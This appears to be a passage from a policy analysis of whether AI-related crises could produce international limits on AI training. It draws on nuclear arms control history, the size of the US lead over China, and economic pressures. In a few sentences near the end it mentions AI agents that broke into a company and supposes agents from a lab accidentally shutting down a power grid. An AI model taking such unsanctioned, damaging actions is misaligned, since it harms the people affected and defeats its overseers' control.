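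Hardly anyone outside the company seems to have changed position as a result. Trump still ruled out strong regulation on 19 November, though he conceded that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the US government's testing centre had no permanent leader that month and had stopped publishing its research. Amodei proposed his legal waiting period 20 days after the filing. The acceleration was probably one reason, but he had already asked in September for limits on the rate of progress.

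In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November, the British institute's directors warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They said they were "highly uncertain" about this, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

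Burnham announced his plan for a global agreement in September, before the letter, so the letter did not cause it. Stanciuc reports that he said then that warnings from people who knew about AI had made him think again. On 30 November he added a Cabinet committee, which he will chair, and promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami. The letter may have prompted these steps, but Burnham had other reasons too. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis the day before the letter was dated, and the previous week a cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, which he thought AI had assisted. He also asked the institute to publish the letter, which suggests that he wanted it to persuade other people.

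None of these events led a government to offer a training cap. They mostly changed the positions of people who were already worried, and those people asked for testing, liability or a slower pace.

### What earlier crises produced

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, while messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed the partial test ban. Both ideas were older than the crisis. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, and the crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason to finish. The two sides still disagreed over inspections, so the ban did not cover underground tests.

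Chernobyl produced agreements even faster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it only two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. In September, states adopted two conventions. One obliges a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other arranges emergency assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so the drafters had a starting point. States did not adopt a convention on the safety of reactors themselves until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports, without penalties.

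Both crises produced limited agreements because negotiators had only months while the fear lasted, enough time to finish texts that were nearly ready and needed no intrusive inspections. A hotline and a duty to report accidents required very little of governments. They also addressed the failures that had most embarrassed those governments, slow messages in 1962 and silence in 1986, which reduced the pressure for more demanding measures.

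The American-Chinese incident channel fits this pattern, though it has no rules on what either side must report. After a worse accident, the two governments would probably add such rules, and perhaps shared testing. A training cap could follow quickly only if governments already had a draft text, a register of chips and an inspection method that both sides had tried. Those who want a cap should therefore do most of the technical work before a crisis, even though few politicians are interested then.

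### Does a lead make a state refuse?

One common argument is that the leader refuses limits because it expects to win, and that rivals bargain once they are nearly level. The earlier example supports this. In it, the United States has a 70% chance of winning and values the race at 40. If its chance fell to 55%, it would value the race at only 10, and a much smaller fear of catastrophe would make it accept an equal ceiling.

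The opposite argument is that only a secure leader can risk holding back. A company or country that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still be in front, while one that is a week ahead cannot. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader likewise takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind.

The history of nuclear arms control offers some support for both.

| Date | Balance of power | Proposal | Result |
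|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Only the United States had atomic bombs | International control of atomic energy, after which the United States would give up its bombs | The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb in 1949 |
| 1963 | The United States had several times as many warheads | A ban on tests above ground and under water | Both signed |
| 1964 | The United States was well ahead in long-range missiles | A freeze on missiles and bombers | The Soviet Union refused |
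| 1969–1972 | Rough parity in long-range missiles | Limits on missiles and missile defences | Both signed |

The leader was willing to negotiate in every case, but in 1946 and 1964 it proposed terms that would have kept it ahead, at least for a time, and the laggard refused. Limits on the main weapons became possible only when the Soviet Union reached parity. It did so by increasing its force from about 200 intercontinental missiles in 1964 to more than 1,000 in 1969, so the race got considerably worse first.

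The two arguments are compatible because one is about slowing down alone and the other is about agreeing on an equal limit. A secure leader can pause for a few months without a treaty, but it has little reason to sign one that lets its rival catch up. Rivals that are nearly level find it easier to agree on such a limit.

Current estimates put the United States between the two, with a lead large enough for Trump to want to keep it but too small to allow much safety work. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months, which roughly matches Amodei's estimate. The two-month delay that Lifland expects from a legal waiting period would use up more than a quarter of a seven-month lead.

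The gap is also uncertain, partly because companies keep their best models in-house. If American officials think they have a 70% chance of winning and Chinese officials think they have a 50% chance, at least one side is too optimistic. The United States values the race at 40 and China values it at 0, whereas the two values would add up to zero if both sides held the same beliefs. Shared testing could show both sides how large the gap is, but only if it included unreleased models.

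AI-accelerated research could widen the gap. If American companies were six months ahead and began to advance twice as fast while Chinese companies continued at the old speed, after a year the Americans would be ahead by 18 months of progress at the Chinese speed. They could then pause for much longer without losing their lead, but would have less reason to accept an equal ceiling. China would have more reason to want one and to consider sabotage.

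A narrower gap might not bring bargaining straight away either. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, and the usual conclusion in Washington was that the United States had to compete harder. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States expanded its missile and space programmes, though it also began test-ban talks a year later. A leading country that sees its advantage shrinking is likely to try to restore it first, and may bargain only when it concludes that it cannot.

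### Job losses and falling investment

Large job losses would make voters angrier about AI, but they would also be a sign that AI was valuable, so a government might see unemployment and G rise together. The United States would collect taxes on its AI companies' profits and could use them to compensate workers, but a country that imports its AI would lose the jobs without gaining the profits. Middle powers might therefore become the keenest supporters of limits, although a training cap would do little to restore jobs that existing models had already replaced.

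A fall in AI investment would reduce what a leader gives up by accepting a cap. In the earlier table, a leader that forgoes gains of 70 faces a total cost of 79 when detection is good. If a crash cut the forgone gains to 40, the total cost would drop to 49. But officials might conclude that dangerous AI was further away. If that halved the benefit of joining from 80 to 40, the leader would refuse despite the lower cost. Companies short of money would resist paying for inspections, and bankrupt ones might sell their chips cheaply to unmonitored buyers, which would make verification harder.

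The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that the expense of an arms race can lead a weaker state to accept an unequal limit. After the First World War, naval spending took about a third of Japan's national budget. Japan agreed to keep three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each kept, in return for their promise not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands. Japan came to resent the ratio and ended the treaty as soon as its terms allowed. China might likewise accept a freeze for a while if the AI race became too expensive.

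### When an accident speeds up the race

An accident may persuade governments to restrain AI, but it may also show them what AI can do. A general who reads about 700 agents breaking into a company might worry about losing control of such agents, or might want to acquire them. Attacks also increase demand for better defences. Burnham said there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Defenders will want the strongest models they can get, which gives developers another reason to train them.

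Blame could make this worse. If a Chinese model caused the accident, American hawks could argue that China must not be allowed to lead, and Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States after an American one. Each government would see the danger as a reason to win the race. The July break-in was an accident that involved two companies in one country and did little damage. By contrast, radiation from Chernobyl crossed borders, which gave foreign governments a direct interest in new rules, and in the missile crisis each side could see that it might be destroyed.

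The most dangerous accident would be one that looked like an attack. If AI agents from an American laboratory shut down a Chinese power grid, the Chinese government would have to decide within hours whether anyone had ordered it. American officials could use the incident channel to help explain that it was an accident, but only if both governments had staffed the channel by then.
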